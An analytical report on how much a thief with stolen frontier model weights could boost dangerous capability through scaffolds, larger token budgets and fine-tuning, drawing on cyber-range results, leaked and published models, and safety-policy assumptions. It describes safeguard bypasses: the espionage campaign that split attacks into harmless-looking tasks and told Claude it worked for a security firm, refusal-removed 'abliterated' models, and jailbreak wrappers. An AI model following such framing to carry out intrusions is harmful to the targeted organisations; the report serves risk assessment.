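A developer might reply that a thief would struggle to match its scaffolds, let alone improve on them. OpenAI trained its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol's low scores puzzled the company at first, but it found what ARC Prize's harness was missing by examining the model's attempts. Developers also have a commercial reason to build good scaffolds, because customers pay for products that rely heavily on them, such as OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Google DeepMind (2026) says that CodeMender, calling a small model up to five times for each report, could compete with much larger models on CyberGym, a test built on real software flaws. The rivals' scores came from their own makers,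 so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Google is good at building scaffolds for security work. Wallace and colleagues gained no more than four points when they tried to improve gpt-oss by choosing among several next actions, which also fits the view that an outsider could add little.

Results on hacking tests are less reassuring. Turtayev and colleagues, a small outside team using ordinary methods, got GPT-4o to solve 79 of 85 tasks. They think this contradicts OpenAI's own report on the model, which they took to suggest that frontier models could not do cybersecurity, though OpenAI had used different tasks. They also cite Project Naptime, in which Google's security researchers redesigned the agent for two of Meta's tests of exploiting software flaws. Scores rose from 5% to 100% on one and from 24% to 76% on the other. Both cases date from 2024, and developers' tests have probably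 improved since.

A developer can also have an excellent scaffold but not use it when testing for dangerous abilities. The team that runs those tests may not be the one that builds the coding product, and outside evaluators may have to use a generic scaffold. OpenAI says that ARC-AGI-3 was not the first public benchmark on which a generic harness had discarded its models' reasoning and produced surprisingly low scores. A regulator who relied on such a test would overestimate the margin, however good the developer's own scaffold was.

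The thief doesn't need to be better than the developer at building scaffolds, either. OpenAI describes the two settings in public, and someone running stolen weights could keep the model's reasoning by not deleting it. Wei and colleagues published their code, as did Turtayev and colleagues. An insider who copies the weights may also be able to copy the developer's scaffold. A scaffold written in 2028 can run a model stolen in 2026, so the thief can also use any scaffolds the developer releases to its customers in the meantime. To keep its estimate of the margin up to date, the developer would have to continue retesting the old weights with new scaffolds for as long as the stolen copy was worth using.

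## Measurements of ability as more computing is spent per task

Spending more inference compute is the easiest change for a thief to make. It can be as simple as raising a limit and paying for the extra tokens, while writing a better scaffold takes some programming skill. Until late 2025, extra compute seldom made much difference in hacking tests. Many models lost track of their progress or could not recover from mistakes, so a bigger budget mostly made their failed attempts longer. AISI has since measured much larger gains in newer models.

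### How extra tokens help

A model can use extra tokens for longer reasoning, more turns within one attempt, or fresh attempts. Researchers call lengthening a single attempt serial scaling and making several separate attempts parallel scaling. Both help most when the model gets feedback on whether it has succeeded.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) kept long attempts going by using compaction whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens.

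The token budgets in these studies allow less work than their size suggests, because a model processes its recent history again at every turn and evaluators count that text each time. If the history averages 100,000 tokens, a budget of 100 million tokens lasts about 1,000 turns.

### Log-linear curves

In hacking tests, success tends to rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the AI security company Irregular, reports that every doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. The same is then true of every tenfold increase:

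S(N) = a + b × log₁₀(N),

where N is the number of tokens per attempt, S is the success rate, a is a constant and b is the gain from each tenfold increase.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 1.4 tenfold increases, so b, the gain per tenfold increase, is about 18 points. At that rate, 500 million tokens would bring the model to about 48%. The gains must eventually shrink because no success rate can exceed 100%.

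The first increases are therefore cheap for a thief, but later ones quickly become expensive. An evaluator who stops adding compute while scores are still rising has measured only a lower bound on the model's ability.

### The cyber ranges

The clearest measurements come from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (March 2026), which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from looking around the network to stealing data from a protected database. The other simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and this required no particular technical skill from the operator.

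The 59% must be a relative gain. A gain of 59 percentage points on a 32-step attack would be about 19 steps, but the best of the seven models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of only 16 steps in total with up to 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. With 10 million tokens, it averaged 9.8. A 59% increase on 9.8 is 15.6, which rounds to 16, so the figure probably describes this model. It gained about 6 steps, or 19% of the whole attack.

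Over the same eighteen months, newer models raised the average at 10 million tokens from 1.7 steps (OpenAI's GPT-4o) to 9.8. Giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens added about three quarters as many steps as the newer models did.

However, the steps take unequal amounts of time. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that these would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, leaving more than half of the work in the last 10 steps. AISI's later posts put the whole attack at 20 hours. On the industrial range, even the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps.

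AISI saw no plateau in the March study, but later data are more mixed. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if, by its end, it was gaining less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On the company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off at a high one. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at the token limit.

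These two versions of Mythos Preview also show how quickly new models overtook the March results. The earlier version completed the company attack in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed the industrial attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10. No model finished the company attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attack.

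The ranges are easier than most real networks because the model starts with access, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. A real defender might notice an intruder long before the thousandth command. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also argues that evaluations should include active defenders.

### Hacking compared with other work

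AISI and Irregular also ran shorter, self-contained hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Models released in November 2025 kept improving at budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older ones gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models rather than the scaffolds, but it found that newer models gained more than older ones even with the same type of scaffold.

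McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, then studied seven benchmarks, including the company network and a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. They tested up to 12 models. All ten models that attempted the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Outside hacking, the benefit of going beyond the usual budget varied widely:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
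|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

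The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains in software work are small partly because the usual budgets there are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The HealthBench result is harder to explain by the size of the usual budget, because no model gained much from a budget hundreds of times larger.

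Newer models did better with large budgets mainly because they solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently. They also needed fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks in that analysis, but this contributed less. However, according to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the score rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one. A long task needs many steps before anything works, so a short attempt may end too early to be useful. Reaching 61% in practice also requires someone to pick out the right answer from the ten.

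### Scores under a 2.5-million-token cap

Some of AISI's best-known results come from much smaller token budgets. AISI tracks progress in hacking with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, based on tests that limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task.

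AISI acknowledges that this cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. It keeps the cap to compare old and new models on the same terms. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon from its existing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the cap. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time.

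In its later study, AISI estimated how much the token cap had reduced measured ability. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours. Progress also looked faster at the higher budget, with a doubling time of 40 to 50 days, compared with 67 to 91 days at the lower one, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

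A token cap like this could lead a developer that has paused to think it has a safety margin when it doesn't. Suppose the danger threshold were a time horizon of 8 hours (an invented figure). A test with 2.5 million tokens would put the best models at 2 hours, well below the threshold. With 50 million tokens, the same models would exceed it without any retraining or a better scaffold.

AISI chose its token cap to measure a trend, and does not use it everywhere. It gives models 50 million tokens on its harder capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on the ranges. A reader who treats a time horizon from the trend as an upper limit on a model's ability will overestimate the safety margin.

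### Why gpt-oss gained so little

These results seem to contradict OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss, in which extra answers did not raise a biology score and hacking improved only slowly with repeated attempts. The type of task partly explains the difference. The biology test asked multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge, and a model cannot check its answers to these by running a command. HealthBench also tests knowledge without tools, and even 2026 models gained almost nothing on it from larger budgets. AISI suggests that extra compute may help less when feedback is missing, late or unreliable.

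In its biology tests, OpenAI used the extra compute to generate many separate answers and took the most common one. In AISI's hacking tests, a model could work on one attempt for a long time, see the effects of its commands and learn when it had succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised the score by 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they did not. The 9.3-point figure overstates the gain, because they counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right.

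In hacking, newer models tend to gain more from extra computing. Gpt-oss, from August 2025, wasted time on slow commands and badly used tools, the kind of weakness that made larger budgets unproductive before November 2025. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that on the company network, GPT-4o stops improving early, while the newest models improve steeply past 1 million tokens. Generation is probably not the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI's o3 is older than gpt-oss and its score on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks was still rising at 50 million tokens.

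The gpt-oss result is therefore a poor guide to how much extra compute would improve a stolen 2026 model at hacking. It may be a better guide to biology, because a thief who wants help with a biological weapon will usually have to wait for laboratory results to learn whether an answer was right. However, none of the seven benchmarks measures that kind of help.

### Thousands of dollars on one kind of problem

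AISI's budgets were large for a test, but a determined attacker could spend much more. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) provides a harmless example of much heavier spending. It introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This check is almost perfectly reliable and costs very little, which makes the benchmark well suited to heavy spending.

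Each of five models got one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets or a different setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems for more than $220,000, compared with two for roughly $20,000 in the original run. The average cost per solved problem rose from about $10,000 to $44,000.

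One of the three came from an underestimate of Astra's prices. OpenAI had not yet published them, so Epoch AI measured Astra's spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate in *FrontierMath Erdős* that attempts which reached the $300 limit had really cost $545 to $572. The extra money allowed Astra to solve one more problem, for $405, but they left that solution out of the official score.

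Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more finds more solutions. Astra solved two of the five problems in only one of three attempts each, so a single attempt could easily have missed them. But it failed on 56 other problems after two to five attempts at each, or 172 attempts in total. Because Epoch AI varied the setup as well as the budget, the results do not form a proper scaling curve.

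They do not mark a lasting limit either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Those solutions may owe more to a better model than to more computing per task, and someone who stole Astra's weights would not have the better model.

### What an attempt costs

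A customer can run AISI's 100-million-token attack on the company network for about $80 or less per attempt, according to the cost limit McFadyen and colleagues list. Attempts at AISI's shorter tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

The price is low because most of the tokens are text the model has already read, which is cheaper to process again if the computer has stored its earlier work. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of AI agents, counts a stored input token as a tenth of a new input token and an output token as two new input tokens. An attempt that used, for illustration, 95 million stored tokens, 4 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens would be equivalent to 9.5 + 4 + 2 = 15.5 million new input tokens. At an assumed $5 per million, it would cost about $78, compared with about $505 without the saving on stored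 tokens.

The newest models may cost more. Astra costs about twice as much per token as Sol, and at double AISI's price an attempt would cost $160. AISI and Irregular account for failed attempts by using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A model that succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts at $160 each costs about $267 per success. As the budget per attempt grows, the cost per success first falls and then rises, because extra turns eventually go to attempts that can no longer succeed. An attacker who knows which budget gives the lowest cost per success can stop an unsuccessful attempt at that point and start a new one.

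AISI finds that the number of tokens needed for a successful attempt at a job grows with the time the job takes a person, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. A job that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. Jobs that take a person an hour need millions of tokens, and jobs that take a week need billions. At $80 per 100 million tokens, or $800 per billion, a week-long job would cost at least a few thousand dollars.

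### The thief's own hardware

A thief cannot buy tokens from the developer without being watched, and so has to run the stolen model on other computers. Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, but DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, allows a rough estimate of the hardware required. At one byte each, its weights take up 671 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone require nine chips. A thief would probably use two servers with eight chips each, which leaves room for the text the model is processing. A model three times as large would require 26 chips for its weights, or four servers with 32 chips in total.

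At the earlier rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 32 chips cost $64 an hour. Astra's successful attempts at the Erdős problems took between 5 and 84 hours. If a hacking attempt took 20 hours and was the only one running on the chips, it would cost $1,280, far more than a customer pays. But the chips can run many attempts at once because every attempt uses the same weights. Assuming 20 attempts run together, each would cost $64, though the number that can run together depends on the model and the software.

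On these assumptions, a professional hacker with $10,000, the most RAND allows for an OC2 operation, could rent the chips for six and a half days and make about 150 attempts. A criminal group that spent another $1 million, the same amount RAND assumes for its break-in, could rent them for 21 months.

The cost would therefore probably not stop a criminal group, but running the model could be difficult. The group would need someone who can split the model across several servers and keep it running, and an unpublished architecture may not work with the free software used for open-weight models. The group would also have to buy the chips or rent them without attracting attention. Directing the model once it works takes much less skill than setting it up. RAND saw one AI model save time and money by building on a different model's earlier progress against the same target, so real attacks may sometimes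 be cheaper than estimates based on benchmarks.

A state can hire the engineers and use its own data centres, where no rental company keeps records. But on a log-linear curve, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same amount of ability, so a state that spends 100 times as much as a gang on one attempt gains only two of those increments. On the company network, Opus 4.6 would complete about 12 more steps, if the trend continued that far. A state would often do better to make thousands of ordinary attempts against different targets, or to search thousands of programs for flaws.

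Falling prices would let both kinds of thief use more tokens per attempt. If tokens became ten times cheaper after a theft, the same $80 would buy a billion of them, and the stolen model might complete another 6 steps without any new technique. A developer can allow for some of this by testing the model with larger token budgets before relying on a pause. Ten attempts at a billion tokens each would cost about $8,000 at AISI's price, a small fraction of the cost of training the model.

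## What outsiders have done with leaked, published and hosted models

Nobody has publicly documented a thief like the one in these calculations, who steals a frontier model's weights and then makes the model more capable. In the Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper notes that few cases are known of malicious actors stealing any model's weights.

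On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for details of their defences. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. In April, a group of senators had asked AI companies whether they believed they could "robustly secure model weights" against Chinese threat actors, among other questions (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Congress does not seem to have a full list of incidents.

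The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* lists several cases in which outsiders or employees obtained AI companies' internal information or code, but not model weights. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal messages. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In July three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI says this repository does not contain its weights, but such code might help someone who obtained the weights separately.

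The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. A company may not notice that someone has copied a file, and a state that wants to keep its access has good reason to stay quiet. Anthropic's stock market filing names state-backed hackers, insiders and people who take jobs under false identities as threats to its data and models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies routinely list such risks before they sell shares, so their inclusion does not suggest a theft has occurred.

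The closest substitutes for stolen models are those that leaked, those that developers published, and those that attackers used through the developer's own service. These cases provide evidence about how quickly outsiders improve a model, what they pay and who does the work. They provide almost no evidence about danger thresholds, because hardly anyone tested the same model for dangerous abilities before and after the changes.

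### LLaMA and the $600 fine-tune

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and anybody could then get a copy.

Hobbyists first worked on running the models on cheap hardware. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which ran LLaMA on a laptop. It stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the smallest model from roughly 14 gigabytes to about 4.

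Three days later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University released *Alpaca*, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that followed instructions. Plain LLaMA only continued a text, so a user who typed a question might get more questions back. The Stanford team had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500, then fine-tuned LLaMA on them for less than $100. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight chips, or 24 chip-hours, which is about 0.03% of the 82,432 chip-hours that Meta's paper on LLaMA reports for the original training.

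The team compared Alpaca's answers with those of the OpenAI model that had written its training examples, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The Stanford researchers could get the weights legitimately from Meta, so Alpaca did not depend on the leak. But they published their data and method, so anyone with a leaked copy could do the same. Another programmer soon released a version of the method that took only a few hours on a single gaming graphics card.

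On 30 March a group from several American universities released Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Training cost about $300. The group used GPT-4 to grade answers to 80 questions and reported that Vicuna achieved more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but called this evaluation "non-scientific".

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models on ChatGPT's output, and human raters liked the models' answers. But on more targeted tests, the fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style better than its factual knowledge.

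Much of the improvement in Alpaca and Vicuna therefore came from making LLaMA's existing abilities easier to use. An evaluator who tested only plain LLaMA would have badly underestimated it, but one who first spent $600 on fine-tuning would have seen most of what outsiders achieved that month. The speed is still notable, because students, academics and hobbyists with small budgets got from Meta's announcement to Vicuna in less than five weeks.

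### Miqu

In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed within days that it was one of his company's models. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, and Mensch described it as old.

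Mistral had given the customer a copy of the weights, so nobody needed to break into Mistral's own network. A developer that shares weights with customers or cloud companies has to rely on their security too.

The leaked files were also compressed, with each weight stored at low precision, which was fine for running the model but awkward for training it. Outsiders soon converted the files to a format suitable for fine-tuning, though this could not restore the lost precision. They then fine-tuned the model and made "merges", which combine the weights of several models or repeat some of one model's layers. One hobbyist built a 120-billion-parameter version from Miqu's own layers without further training.

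It is hard to tell how much better these versions were, because their makers mostly relied on general tests they ran themselves or on impressions from chat and role-play. Small differences on such tests can come from the choice of prompt or settings. Miqu is good evidence that people will start modifying a leaked model within days, even from a damaged copy, but not that they can make it much more capable.

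### Published models in military and commercial hands

People can get published weights without stealing them, so published models show what a wider range of people do with weights. Many alter the models to stop them refusing requests. CBS News reports that a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual word for a model altered in this way, returns more than 8,000 models. That figure shows how common the practice is but doesn't measure any added ability.

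Others adapt the models to a particular job. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, 2024) described a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. The researchers built ChatBIT from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather and process intelligence and answer questions about military matters. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce this on someone who already had the weights.

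The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. According to Pomfret and Pang, the researchers did not explain how they measured this or say whether anybody was using the system. They had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogues, which Meta's head of AI research called a tiny amount compared with the data used to train most models. Meta also argued that a single outdated American model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in its own AI.

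Meta's argument is reasonable as it applies to ChatBIT's performance. A 13-billion-parameter model was far behind the frontier in 2024, and answering questions about military documents is very different from designing a weapon. But the case shows that researchers with military ties will adapt a foreign model, even a fairly weak one, when they can get the weights for free. They would presumably be more interested in a stolen frontier model.

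A well-funded company can do more. In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 and claimed that it performed about as well as the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reports that Anysphere later disclosed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, Moonshot's published model. If the claim is right, Anysphere brought another company's model close to the frontier in programming, which is much nearer to Karnofsky's worry than Alpaca was. But the claim is Anysphere's own, and without Kimi's score on the same tests we cannot tell how much of Composer 2's ability Anysphere added.

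### An espionage campaign run through Claude

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, says that a group the company believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic had detected the campaign that September. Its later stock market filing cites the case and mentions a limited number of successful intrusions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

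The attackers had no access to Claude's weights. They built a framework, in effect a scaffold, that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed these to several copies of Claude. Each task looked fairly harmless by itself, and the attackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company. The framework connected Claude to ordinary tools for scanning networks and testing passwords. It also recorded the attack's progress, so the attack could continue over several days without a person re-explaining it.

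Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The framework relied mostly on freely available security tools rather than new malware. It seems to have let a few people attack many targets at once, but there is little sign that it enabled attacks that skilled hackers could not have carried out themselves. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down.

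Readers have to take much of Anthropic's account on trust. The company did not name the victims, publish the technical traces that other defenders would need to look for the same attackers, or explain how it arrived at the figure of 80% to 90%. It also had to correct an early version of the report, which gave the request rate as thousands per second when it was often several per second. Anthropic sells AI for defending networks, so it benefits when people take AI-driven attacks seriously, although admitting that spies had misused its product was not good publicity.

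Even if every detail is accurate, the case can't be used to calculate G, the thief's gain. That would require comparing the results with those of the same version of Claude without the framework, or of the same hackers without Claude. Controlled experiments such as Turtayev and colleagues' are much better for measuring G. The campaign does add evidence that a capable group will make the effort to build a scaffold for a real operation, even when it has to deceive the model.

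Somebody with stolen weights would not have to split up tasks to hide their purpose, and the developer would have no requests to inspect.

### Criminal "custom models"

Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums have advertised AI models supposedly built for fraud and hacking, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Researchers who examined these products have mostly found wrappers, which pass a customer's request to an existing model along with instructions meant to prevent a refusal. Most of these products are therefore not evidence that criminals can train models or could improve a stolen one.

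*Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 malicious services and identified only eight underlying models. It also collected 182 prompts that the services used to bypass public models' safeguards. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer products that used the WormGPT name and concluded that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral's Mixtral. Google's threat researchers reported in early 2026 that Xanthorox, a product advertised as a custom model, relied on several existing ones, including Google's own Gemini.

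Criminals also steal access to models. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack program that Symantec, a security company, discovered by setting up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model. The program's operators sent the decoy their complete instructions, which directed the model to look for new targets, break in through known weaknesses, steal data and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval and choose from about 74 tools.

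In AISI's tests, about $80 pays for roughly 1,000 turns, so 100,000 steps would cost about $8,000 at that rate. With a hijacked model, the owner pays this bill, and the operators stay anonymous and avoid having a provider close their account. Someone who steals access gets some of the advantages of having the weights without needing any hardware, but can lose the model at any moment and cannot fine-tune it.

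The decoy recorded the instructions without carrying them out, so this case does not show how well the program works. Symantec's researchers said none of the individual techniques was new. But it was unusual that the operators had combined them into a program that could run a whole campaign by itself, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. The operators were apparently able to write an ambitious scaffold, which they used to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

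Most criminals seem to take whatever model is easiest to reach and put their effort into the software and prompts around it. This makes it less likely that an ordinary gang would fine-tune a stolen frontier model well, but that matters less if one skilled group does the work and rents out the result. Buyers of access to the enhanced model would not need to know how it was made, just as WormGPT's buyers did not need to know how to get past a model's safeguards.

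### Copying from outputs on a large scale

The largest known efforts to copy capabilities from frontier models use distillation, which means training another model on their answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic's first disclosure, in February, covered three laboratories, more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Later reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained new models on GPT-6 Astra's answers rest largely on anonymous sources, and Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

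If the accusations are accurate, these campaigns, though not weight theft, were run by companies that have the engineers, chips and training software to improve a stolen model. Most of the criminals described above lack these resources. Such companies could also fine-tune stolen weights on a newer model's answers, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did with published weights.

Developers are making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, a company that can no longer learn enough from a model's answers has more reason to want its weights.

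## What safety rules assume about thieves, and where they would place a pause

The best reply to Karnofsky's objection is that good evaluations already account for a thief's improvements. If evaluators remove a model's refusals, fine-tune it and give it the best tools, they see roughly what a thief would get, and the margin they report is real. Several developers have promised some of this testing in their safety rules. How well the reply works depends on what kind of thief those developers assume and how far ahead they try to anticipate improvements.

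### One per cent and a factor of six

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September, a month before Karnofsky's post. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to strengthen its security before training an ASL-3 model.

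Anthropic's definition of ASL-3 already accounted for improvements a thief might make. A model qualified if it could do something dangerous immediately or after post-training work that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. Anthropic reasoned that a thief could almost certainly remove refusals for that price, so refusals did not affect a model's level.

A 1% budget depends on what the developer spent, not on what the thief can afford. RAND puts GPT-4's cost at $78 million, so the budget would be $780,000. For a model that cost $1 billion, it would be $10 million, more than most criminals could raise. A 1% budget would not have covered the fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, so a model that needed such fine-tuning to become dangerous would have stayed at ASL-2.

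Anthropic also set a sixfold buffer. Its tests were meant to flag a model while its "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing, was still a sixth of the dangerous level. The company planned to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Training could use up much of this buffer before any theft. Suppose a model narrowly avoids setting off the alarm, and training continues until the next test, which comes at four times the effective compute. The remaining margin is then 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. A thief could push the model over the line with a method that the evaluators had not used and that is worth a factor of two. Anthropic had designed the buffer mainly so that training could continue safely during evaluations, but it did foresee that more dangerous models might need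 a larger buffer because post-training methods keep improving.

### A thief with moderate resources

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped both numbers. According to the changelog, methods written into a policy can go out of date, and the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine the size of a buffer. Evaluators instead had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements".

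In a footnote, Anthropic defines "widely accessible" as available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. It also says it leaves headroom in case someone steals the model "in the months following testing" and improves it past a threshold, which is almost exactly the scenario that worried Karnofsky. Anthropic adds that such effects are very difficult to estimate.

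The testing rules also required evaluators to assume that someone might steal the weights, and therefore to test versions without safety training. Evaluators had to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use, and do at least some basic fine-tuning themselves. They also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests, which was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of new methods.

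Someone who fits the footnote's description could do little that these evaluators had not considered. But an insider who copies the weights may also copy the confidential training code, and a government can build custom infrastructure. A thief can also keep the weights for years, while the forecast covers only the time until the next test.

The forecast determines how well Anthropic protects the weights. A model below the thresholds needed only ASL-2 security, which should stop most opportunistic attackers. Even ASL-3 security was not meant to stop a state that specifically targeted Anthropic. The policy's justification was that further tests should confirm that the model would not help such a state much. If those tests missed something, the model would have the least protection against the thief best able to improve it.

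### The 2026 version

The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers stronger thieves. For models that could replace scarce experts in creating new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that developers show why even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with "stolen or modified model weights". Its example of such a group is a programme with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading universities. For models that could automate AI research, the recommendation extends to teams backed by the most powerful states. In both cases it suggests security roughly at RAND's level SL4, which RAND designed to stop most OC4 operations, though the exact requirement depends on the strongest plausible attackers.

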